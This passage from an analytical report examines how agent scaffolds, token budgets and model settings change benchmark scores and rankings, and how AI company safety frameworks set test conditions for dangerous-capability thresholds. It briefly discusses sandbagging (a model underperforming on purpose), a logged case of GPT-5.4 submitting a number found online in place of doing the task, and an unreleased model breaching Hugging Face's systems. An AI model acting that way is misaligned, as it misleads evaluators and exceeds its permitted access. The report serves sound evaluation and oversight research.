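| *V*(model × scaffold) | How much models differ in which scaffolds suit them | Noise, which more tasks do not reduce |
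| *V*(rest) | Everything else, including luck in a single run | Noise, which more tasks do reduce |

All four are variances on the log-odds scale, where a success probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The fourth has a fixed value of about 3.3 on that scale. The formula omits the scaffold's average effect on all models because, as before, that effect cancels out.

The estimates of *R* for the nine benchmarks run from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947. Under the bell-shaped distributions that the method assumes, two scaffolds would put a share arccos(*R*)/π of model pairs in opposite orders. That is about 45% of pairs for Online-Mind2Web and 18% for CORE-Bench Hard, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings. Some of these disagreements would be chance results between nearly equal models,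 so the share of true reversals is lower.

A low *R* can result from large scaffold effects or from a small *V*(model), which means that the models differ little. Hardy and colleagues stress that their figures depend on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark.

Individual benchmarks also have less data than the total number of runs suggests. Each has only two or three scaffolds, and only models that ran in more than one scaffold give direct evidence about interactions. On USACO, a set of programming problems, Hardy and colleagues list 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. By the same count, only two of 24 models ran in both scaffolds on the SWE-bench selection, although Kapoor and colleagues had reported twelve comparisons for it. Estimates for these two benchmarks must depend heavily on the method's starting assumptions. Online-Mind2Web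 has more models that ran in both scaffolds, but still only ten. The τ-bench data include the scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had rejected.

### Why more tasks do not solve the problem

Hardy and colleagues also estimate the reliability of rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold combinations and of models alone. Reliability is between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark for the combinations, but ranges from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. A leaderboard can therefore be reliable evidence that one combination beats another without showing which of the underlying models is more capable.

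Adding tasks, the usual remedy for an unreliable test, would do little here. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks average out luck and the choice of tasks, but they all run in the same scaffold, so they don't average out its effect.

Adding a scaffold improves the reliability of the model ranking more than adding tasks, because the model × scaffold interaction is then averaged over two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues pooled all nine benchmarks and estimated that, within a typical benchmark, *V*(model) is about 0.88, *V*(model × task) 0.77 and *V*(model × scaffold) 0.43. These estimates imply a reliability of roughly 0.65 with 100 tasks and one scaffold. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.67, while a second scaffold with the same 100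 tasks would raise it to 0.79. A developer with money for twice as many runs should therefore spend it on a second scaffold, at least if it resembles the ones on this leaderboard.

Combining benchmarks also makes rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 for a ranking based on all nine benchmarks, compared with 0.44 for one benchmark with the same total number of tasks. But that ranking measures general ability as an agent. A capability threshold for biological weapons concerns one domain, and a model's skill at rebooking flights has little bearing on it. Combining several different biology benchmarks might offer a similar benefit, though nobody has shown this with leaderboard data.

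### A finding of stable ranks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses much the same data but seems to support the opposite conclusion. It reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold changes, while predictions of scores get worse. The study covers 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, seven from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard plus Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

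Ndzomga wanted to make testing cheaper. He kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved, then checked whether this smaller test ranked agents (models in particular scaffolds) in the same order as the full test. In the check most relevant here, he chose the tasks without using any results from one scaffold, then tested them on agents in that scaffold. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the average Kendall correlation between the short and full rankings was 0.80, so 90% of agent pairs were in the same order in both.

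This does not conflict with the findings of Hardy and colleagues, because both of Ndzomga's rankings come from the same runs. If BrowserUse suits Claude models, they will do well with it on both the short test and the full one. He never compares a model's rank in one scaffold with its rank in another. On Online-Mind2Web, his rankings held up well when he checked them with an unseen scaffold, although Hardy and colleagues found the least agreement between scaffolds on this benchmark. His results fit their finding that rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold are reliable.

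Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the full test includes the short test's tasks. On Terminal-Bench, 39 tasks chosen at random reproduced the full ranking as well as Ndzomga's selection of 39 did. His method made more difference on the smaller benchmarks.

The result on scores matters more for fixed capability thresholds. When agents came from an unseen scaffold, the short test explained 65% of the variation in full scores, compared with 90% when one agent was left out at a time. Ndzomga advises against using the short test for claims about absolute capability. A further reason to avoid it in dangerous-capability testing is that the method drops tasks few agents solve, because they do little to separate today's agents. Those may be the tasks that show when a model has become dangerous.

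### Comparing the same models in two scaffolds

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for reversals directly by taking models that ran in two scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and comparing their order in each. They call this analysis a first pass. On GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark used in one of the experiments above, the Kendall correlation between the rankings in the general-purpose scaffold and a specialised one was 0.17, and about 42% of model pairs changed order. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order mostly held.

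They report substantial reordering on most benchmarks in their main text, but say in their appendix that most pairs of scaffolds preserve the ranking moderately well. With so few models, the data are compatible with either description. If about 13 models ran in both scaffolds on GAIA, as in the data of Hardy and colleagues, a correlation of 0.17 would often arise by chance, whether the underlying rankings were unrelated or agreed moderately.

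Gundlach and colleagues also found a negative correlation on CORE-Bench Hard between its specialised scaffold, CORE-Agent, and Claude Code, despite the benchmark's high reliability of 0.852. This is probably because the Claude Code results come only from Claude models, which are much closer to one another than the full set of 34 models. With 45 tasks, small differences between them are mostly noise.

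### The reported reversal on SWE-bench Pro

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues for publishing scaffold details with every score. It claims that adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. The tool, WarpGrep, is a second AI agent that searches the code for the first.

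Zhang, Xu and colleagues take this comparison from a web page by Morph, the company that sells WarpGrep, so the reversal is a vendor's result about its own product. On that page, *SWE-bench Pro*, Morph says that it ran the benchmark with and without WarpGrep, and that the tool can make an open model outperform the frontier ones. In a separate announcement, Morph advertises that the tool "lifts every major coding model to #1 on SWE-Bench Pro".

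The reported gains do not support a rank reversal either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points to each model's score. If both models got the tool, it could reverse their order only if they had started within 0.1 points of each other. Morph says the public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks, so 0.1 points is less than one task. If only MiniMax got the tool, the comparison shows that a model with WarpGrep can overtake one without it, which is not a rank reversal as defined here. The standard error of a score near 50% on 731 tasks is about 1.8 points, so even the gain is modest relative to the noise, unless Morph made a paired comparison.

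Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with three models in three scaffolds of increasing sophistication. They ran each combination twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The researchers count six reversals in nine comparisons, each covering one pair of models in one pair of scaffolds, but three equally good models would produce 4.5 on average by chance. The largest gap between any two models in the same scaffold was 5 points, and the researchers had chosen these models because they were close on another leaderboard. The scaffold's effect on each model is much clearer, at 8.5 to 13 points, and matters more for a fixed threshold.

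### CORE-Bench and the scaffold that came later

The leaderboards give better evidence that first scores can be far too low. CORE-Bench Hard is the clearest case. In this benchmark, an agent receives a published paper's code and data, with only a short description of how to use them, and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. For some time, most scores on its leaderboard came from CORE-Agent or the general-purpose scaffold. Then Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, submitted results from Claude Code that scored close to the maximum after he corrected a few grading errors by hand. The improvement therefore came partly from the scaffold and partly from correcting the grading.

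Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, repaired or removed them, and added ten new tasks, for a total of 39. They then ran three recent models in several scaffolds. The table shows how many tasks each combination solved. Reasoning settings differed between some runs, so the table is not a pure comparison of scaffolds.

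| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 (medium reasoning) | 33 (high) | 37 (medium) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 (no reasoning) | 32 (reasoning) | 35 (reasoning) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (no reasoning) | 32 (no reasoning) | 36 (adaptive reasoning) |

With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.0002 even in the case least favourable to Codex, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

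CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for this benchmark, was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved every task with it. Opus 4.6 led by 19 tasks when both models used CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 led by one task when both used OpenCode, and also by one when each used its developer's scaffold. A one-task lead is too small to establish a reversal, but a developer that relied on CORE-Agent would have reported a large gap between models that performed almost equally in the other two comparisons.

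Some of the reasons are visible in the logs. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 noticed, rebuilt the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 instead searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 tried to read answers off images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. This worked well when the paper's code had run properly, but was right only about half the time when used as a fallback after the code had failed.

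Equal scores can also hide differences in what a model is able to do. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 tasks. When results from all scaffolds are combined, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved all 39. This overstates what a single setup could achieve, though someone who can check the answers could try several scaffolds. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that, across the leaderboard, the choice of scaffold affects which tasks get solved more than the choice of model does.

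### How much scores rise after the first test

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much various improvements added to a finished model, expressing each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the results, some techniques were equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much pre-training compute, and one agent scaffold, LATS, was equivalent to about 10 times as much. These estimates support the general idea that later improvements can be large, but they don't establish how much margin to leave below a threshold today, because they describe much simpler scaffolds and weaker models than current ones and cannot be converted into points on a test.

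Gundlach and colleagues also report that, in the most extreme cases on the leaderboard, switching to a specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that this saving equals two years of the usual fall in prices. An attack that is too expensive in the evaluator's scaffold could therefore be affordable in another scaffold with the same model.

The best evidence of a gain in test points is the difference between two scores for the same model. The table lists the main cases, which all come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues' survey of published scores, except for the CORE-Bench result.

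| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, corrected version | GPT-5.4 | 51% (CORE-Agent) | 95% (Codex) | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (general-purpose scaffold) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 12% (general-purpose scaffold) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | 59% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (developer's scaffold) | 14–16 |
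| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% (standard scaffold) | 55% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.4 | 70% (initial scaffold) | 77% (automatically improved scaffold) | 7 |

Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, similar in size to the smaller differences here.

Few of these cases strictly show a gain over time. In most, the better scaffold already existed when the evaluators ran the weaker one, and Gundlach and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether scaffolds are improving. The Terminal-Bench result comes closest, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and the improved scaffold appeared the following month. The other cases measure how much performance a second team can get from a model that the first team missed. That is still the right quantity for a safety decision, because many other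 teams will work with the model after its release.

Switching to a better scaffold has typically added roughly 2 to 15 points when the first scaffold was competent and suited the model, but the elicitation gap has been roughly 30 to 45 points when the first scaffold suited the model badly. Both ranges could be too low, because each difference is only a lower limit on the gap for that model and test. They could also be too high. People tend to publish and cite striking differences, so the table probably overstates what a typical evaluator would gain by switching. All the tasks are ordinary coding, research or office work, and the gap on a test of hacking or laboratory planning could be larger or smaller.

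An evaluator who has tried only one scaffold cannot tell which of the two ranges applies. GPT-5.4's 51% in CORE-Agent looked like a normal score for a hard benchmark, and only a test in a second scaffold revealed the problem. A margin of 15 points below a threshold would have been far too small in that case. Testing in a second, quite different scaffold and reading the logs of failed runs is therefore more useful than a wider margin on a single result.

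The gap also differs between models, which matters for comparative triggers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared OpenAI's models in Codex and in Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides only a command line. All of them scored higher in Codex, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. GPT-5.4's advantage over GPT-5 was therefore 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex. The choice of scaffold could decide whether GPT-5.4 exceeds a comparative trigger's margin.

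## What company safety frameworks say about test conditions

A second scaffold can add 2 to 45 points to a model's score, so a safety framework that ties duties to capability needs some rule about how hard testers must try. Most frameworks describe an attacker and leave testers to work out what that attacker could get from the model, rather than naming the scaffold and tools, setting a token budget, or requiring a margin below the threshold. OpenAI adds fairly specific instructions, and Anthropic had some until it removed them in 2026.

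### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity. At the Critical level in any area, it requires safeguards during development as well.

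OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything the attacker in the threat model could get the AI to do. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the "best presently-available scaffolds", and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds, even if they have to make one. How much they do depends on the access attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should also fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can train it further.

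OpenAI does not commit to testing a model with more than one scaffold, but the best scaffold can differ between models. On CORE-Bench, the best one for Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst for GPT-5.4. A team could therefore use a single well-regarded scaffold, believe it had followed OpenAI's framework, and still get a score far below what the model can do.

The instructions also don't specify the token budget or the number of attempts. "Highest-capability settings" presumably covers reasoning effort, but a model on its highest setting can still run out of tokens. In the AI Security Institute's experiment, budgets beyond the usual range raised scores by about 12 points on two benchmarks.

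OpenAI partly makes up for these gaps by treating any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. That is usually the right way to read a score. The company says it takes the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't specify how far below a threshold a model must score. Two reviewers who accept the lower-bound clause could therefore disagree about a model that scores 10 points below the threshold.

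These rules apply to most models through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that it has not reached the threshold and recommend nothing further. The group can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI adopted this arrangement because it was releasing models more often. The settings of the automated tests are very important because a model that scores low on them may never undergo the slower, more realistic tests. The framework does not specify the scores or the settings.

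### When OpenAI tests again

OpenAI applies the framework to new frontier models and to AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, including important ones used only internally. The framework also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing its weights or adding major features, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI is unusually direct here in recognizing that a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same.

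The rule is weaker when someone outside OpenAI makes the change, such as by publishing a better scaffold, because OpenAI has not altered its deployment. The company promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no deadline and doesn't say how large an improvement would require a retest. On CORE-Bench, an outsider's submission with Claude Code showed how far the earlier scores had understated what models could do.

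Models derived from one that has already been assessed usually face fewer requirements. If OpenAI finds a model to be below the High threshold, a smaller or fine-tuned version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but any mistake in assessing the original model carries over to the versions derived from it.

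A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research and sets no separate thresholds for it. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper estimate of what the model would have scored had it tried. The second option is closer to a numerical safety margin than anything in OpenAI's rules for ordinary tests.

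The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI does not say how it would test the rival's model. An outsider usually cannot switch off a competitor's refusals or fine-tune a closed model, so OpenAI would tend to test the rival's model under weaker conditions than it uses for its own models. Any resulting underestimate of the rival's capability would err on the side of caution, because it would give OpenAI less reason to lower its requirements.

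*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, praises OpenAI for thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. It objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Similarly, OpenAI describes the right kind of testing effort in some detail but doesn't say how much is enough.

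### The Frontier Governance Framework and the planned rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document repeats the lower-bound clause, but its rules on assessing risk omit the instructions about settings, scaffolds and refusals.

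OpenAI commits to including "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The margin therefore comes from requiring evidence that a model is below the threshold, and it has no fixed size in points.

This precaution is sensible, but it makes good elicitation more important. OpenAI explains that a low score on some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. A weak scaffold makes ruling out a threshold unreliable because the low score it produces can look ordinary, as GPT-5.4's did in CORE-Agent. The precaution works only when companies realise that the test may have missed something.

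OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds a model's risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that reasoning. A new scaffold or a tenfold larger token budget would be an obvious condition to list. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, for its most capable models, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether its reports to European regulators need updating, and will revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

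Both of OpenAI's frameworks may soon change. In August 2026 the company announced changes after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems and it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in another, called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models are reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, adds that the company is working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before any major reinforcement learning run continues.

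The interim rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) already add requirements when models use tools. OpenAI requires its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is "of Sol capability or higher". This trigger compares models with Sol, an existing OpenAI model, but the announcement does not explain how to decide whether another model matches it. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools.

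These rules conflict somewhat with the elicitation rules. The Preparedness Framework calls for tests with strong tools and almost no refusals, and running such a test on a skilled hacking model is dangerous. OpenAI now requires stricter isolation for these workloads, and in August many of those involving Astra were still paused until they could meet the new standard. A company in that position may temporarily have to choose between a weaker test and no test.

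### Anthropic's earlier rules on elicitation

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation, running new tests every three months, and keeping a sixfold buffer in effective compute between current models and a capability threshold. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

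Anthropic dropped these numbers in October 2024. Testers now had to match the effort expected of real attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. In one domain, its own tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence.

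Anthropic also missed its three-month testing deadline once, by three days, because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then changed the rule to require tests after six months' worth of accumulated post-training improvements, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute if that came first. It said frequent deadlines had left less time for thorough work. Testing less often with better elicitation is probably a good trade when models change slowly, though six months is now a long time in AI development.

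Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept this approach. Testers had to allow for attackers who might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested it without safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy added a minimum requirement that they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

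This description did not specify the scaffold or token budget, so an outsider could not have repeated a test from it. But an auditor could ask whether the tested model had received the fine-tuning and get a yes or no answer.

### What changed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, contains no such minimum, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it sets out what a developer should be able to argue once a model reaches each threshold, and publishes its own evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports. It concedes that, under this approach, one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

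Anthropic's main stated reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

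This argument gives little reason to drop rules about testing, even if it is a good case against unilateral pauses. A company can fine-tune a model and switch off its refusals before a test whether or not its rivals do the same. Doing so takes staff time and computing power, but it does not require the company to hold back a product. The older argument, that prescribed methods go out of date, is more relevant to elicitation. But the minimum in version 2.2 was general enough to go out of date slowly, since models still refuse requests and attackers still fine-tune models.

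A better defence is that test results were no longer clear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Detailed rules for one kind of test matter less once the decision rests on judgement from many kinds of evidence.

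Critics worry about losing fixed thresholds at which a developer has to act. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine in February 2026 that without such thresholds, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that raises the alarm. Test conditions make this problem worse, because a developer that chooses its tests after seeing the model, and then argues from the results, can more easily settle on a condition that gives reassuring results, even unintentionally.

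Anthropic relies on employees and outside reviewers to scrutinize its reasoning. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports. Outside reviewers judge whether a report's analysis is rigorous, and Anthropic wants them to be familiar with the ways capability tests can mislead. This could work better than a checklist, since a good reviewer would ask about the token budget even if no rule mentioned it. But Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out information important to judging the risk.

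### Conditions inside the thresholds

Anthropic no longer prescribes how to test, but some of its thresholds specify who would be using the model. The threshold for new biological or chemical weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates. A model reaches this threshold if the team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team could afford to build its own scaffold, so a test with one attempt and a small token budget would not represent it. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, for whom a simpler setup may be realistic.

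Anthropic and OpenAI both define some biological thresholds by comparison with what people could do without the model, but they use different baselines. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its threshold on helping novices make known weapons. The baseline affects which tools the control group can use in a study that compares people with and without the model. A control group with a 2023 chatbot will probably do better than one limited to a search engine, so the new model will seem to add less.

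OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A test without tools could not show whether a model meets this threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra met it, and likewise describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the clearest limit on resources in any of these documents. A model meets it if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. On the most natural reading, if a piece of work costs $1,000 in researchers' time, a model would have to do it for no more than $5,000. This is in effect a token budget set in dollars, so the number of tokens it allows grows as tokens get cheaper.

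The cost comparison also makes the result depend on the scaffold. Suppose a model in a general scaffold did a researcher's work at 50 times the human cost. If another scaffold cut that cost a hundredfold, the largest saving Gundlach and colleagues found, the model would work at half the human cost and cross the limit with no change in what it can do. Anthropic does not specify which scaffold to use for the comparison, though a company deciding whether to replace its own staff would have good reason to use its best.

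A model can also reach this threshold by speeding up research. The pace of AI progress must double relative to both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation must be a plausible main cause. This measurement involves no scaffold or prompt, but it registers the danger only when the acceleration is under way or already expected. The July revision clarifies that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

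### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a released model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish within 30 days of finding that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed. Because the rule for internal models compares risks rather than capabilities, better safeguards could affect whether it applies, but not whether the rule for released models does.

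Anthropic does not define "significantly", specify the tests, or say whether both models must run in the same scaffold. CORE-Bench results from Nadgir and colleagues show how much the scaffold could matter. Claude Opus 4.6 solved seven more of the 39 tasks than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, one more in Claude Code, and the same number in OpenCode. Reasoning settings also differed in the last two comparisons, and CORE-Bench tests whether models can reproduce published research, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. Still, an evaluator could reasonably call the newer model significantly more capable based on the first result, but would struggle to do so based on the other two.

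Earlier versions of the trigger were more definite. Before the rewrite, a fourfold increase in effective compute required a comprehensive new assessment. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it also promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", which at least fixed the reference model. The reference group now grows with every public analysis, which can include documents released alongside a model.

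A mistake here would have limited consequences. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly released models every three to six months regardless of how they rank, so an overlooked improvement would usually delay a public analysis by some months rather than cancel it. The regular reports also mean that a series of small improvements cannot go unanalyzed for long, which could happen if an exemption passed from one model to the next. The trigger does not determine which safeguards a model gets.

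Comparisons with competitors could have larger effects. If Anthropic has crossed the automated research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It would therefore relax under test conditions that favor a rival's model and tighten under conditions that disadvantage it. Anthropic cannot test competitors' unreleased models, so it would have to infer much about its lead from other evidence.

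### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, relies on early warning evaluations. Their alert thresholds leave a safety margin, because they are meant to be crossed before a model reaches a critical capability level. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolds and other enhancements, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. The company may test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress suggests that the margin has become too small.

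An alert threshold helps when a weak scaffold lowers every model's score by a similar amount. How much it helps depends on its distance from the critical level, which the framework doesn't give in points. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.0 calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Determining this requires comparing the model versions under some test condition.

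Microsoft gives the most detail about methods. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, it tells testers to fine-tune the model for the capability in question, optimise the prompts, try having several copies work together, and connect whatever tools maximise performance. Testers must also account for the resources that attackers would have. Of all these documents, this one comes closest to describing a search for the best condition. Its weak point is the initial screening. Only models that show frontier-level ability on general benchmarks go on to the deeper tests, so the screening settings matter as much as those of OpenAI's automated tests.

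Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, starts from specific threat scenarios. Testers prepare the model to reflect the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker could find at the time, and may consider the attacker's money and access to computing. This matches the threat well on the day of the test. However, Meta has released the weights of many models, and nobody can recall a downloaded model when a better scaffold appears later. The scaffolds available at test time are therefore a poor guide to what such a model will eventually do.

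Meta's framework also contains a comparative trigger. Throughout development, Meta compares a model's results with what it expects from a reference class of similar models, and unexpectedly strong results can lead to further evaluation. A rank reversal would matter here much as it would in Microsoft's screening.

### Benchmark scores as thresholds

The coding company Magic has one of the rare frameworks triggered by a public benchmark score. In its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024, Magic committed to setting up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Until then, it considered its models too weak to need one. The best public models scored just under 50% at the time, so by choosing that threshold Magic was in effect comparing its models with other companies' models.

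Magic quoted those models' scores as pass@1 on the code-generation part of the benchmark, using problems published after each model's training data ended. This fixes the number of attempts and guards against memorised answers, which is more than most frameworks specify. It also assumes that the model writes a program once and submits it, whereas a programmer using an agent would let it run the code, read the errors and try again. The policy also set no token budget, which mattered by January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% on a later set of problems for R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

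Outsiders can check a public score, and Magic supplemented it with private tests of software engineering. But a model that scored 45% under these conditions might have scored well above 50% with a few attempts and a way to run its code. The 50% threshold made sense as an early prompt to prepare. To measure danger, it would also have needed a stated scaffold and budget, and a reason to think that skill at programming contests tracks the harm in question.

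xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set numerical limits of a different kind, on how a system behaves. xAI would release a system only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. The limit on restricted queries makes sense only with safeguards switched on, and a highly capable model that reliably refuses such queries would meet it.

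A limit on the average answer rate also does not show how well a system withstands a persistent user. If a system had a 5% chance of answering any restricted query, independently each time, someone who asked the same question 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. If it always answered the same 5% of queries and never the rest, asking again would not change the result. The average rate is 5% in both cases.

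### How the frameworks compare

None of the versions in the table sets a token budget or a number of attempts for capability tests. The table includes Anthropic's version 2.2 for historical reference.

| Framework | Scaffold and tools | Version of the model tested | Budget or cost | Safety margin | When to test or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Best available scaffolds | Almost no refusals; fine-tuned if weights will be released | Highest-capability settings | Result is a lower bound; no figure | Before deployment, after significant changes to it, and otherwise as needed |
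| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No separate rule | No separate rule | No figure | "Appropriate"; may assume a threshold is crossed if unable to rule it out | Before deployment; reports reconsidered every six months for the most capable models |
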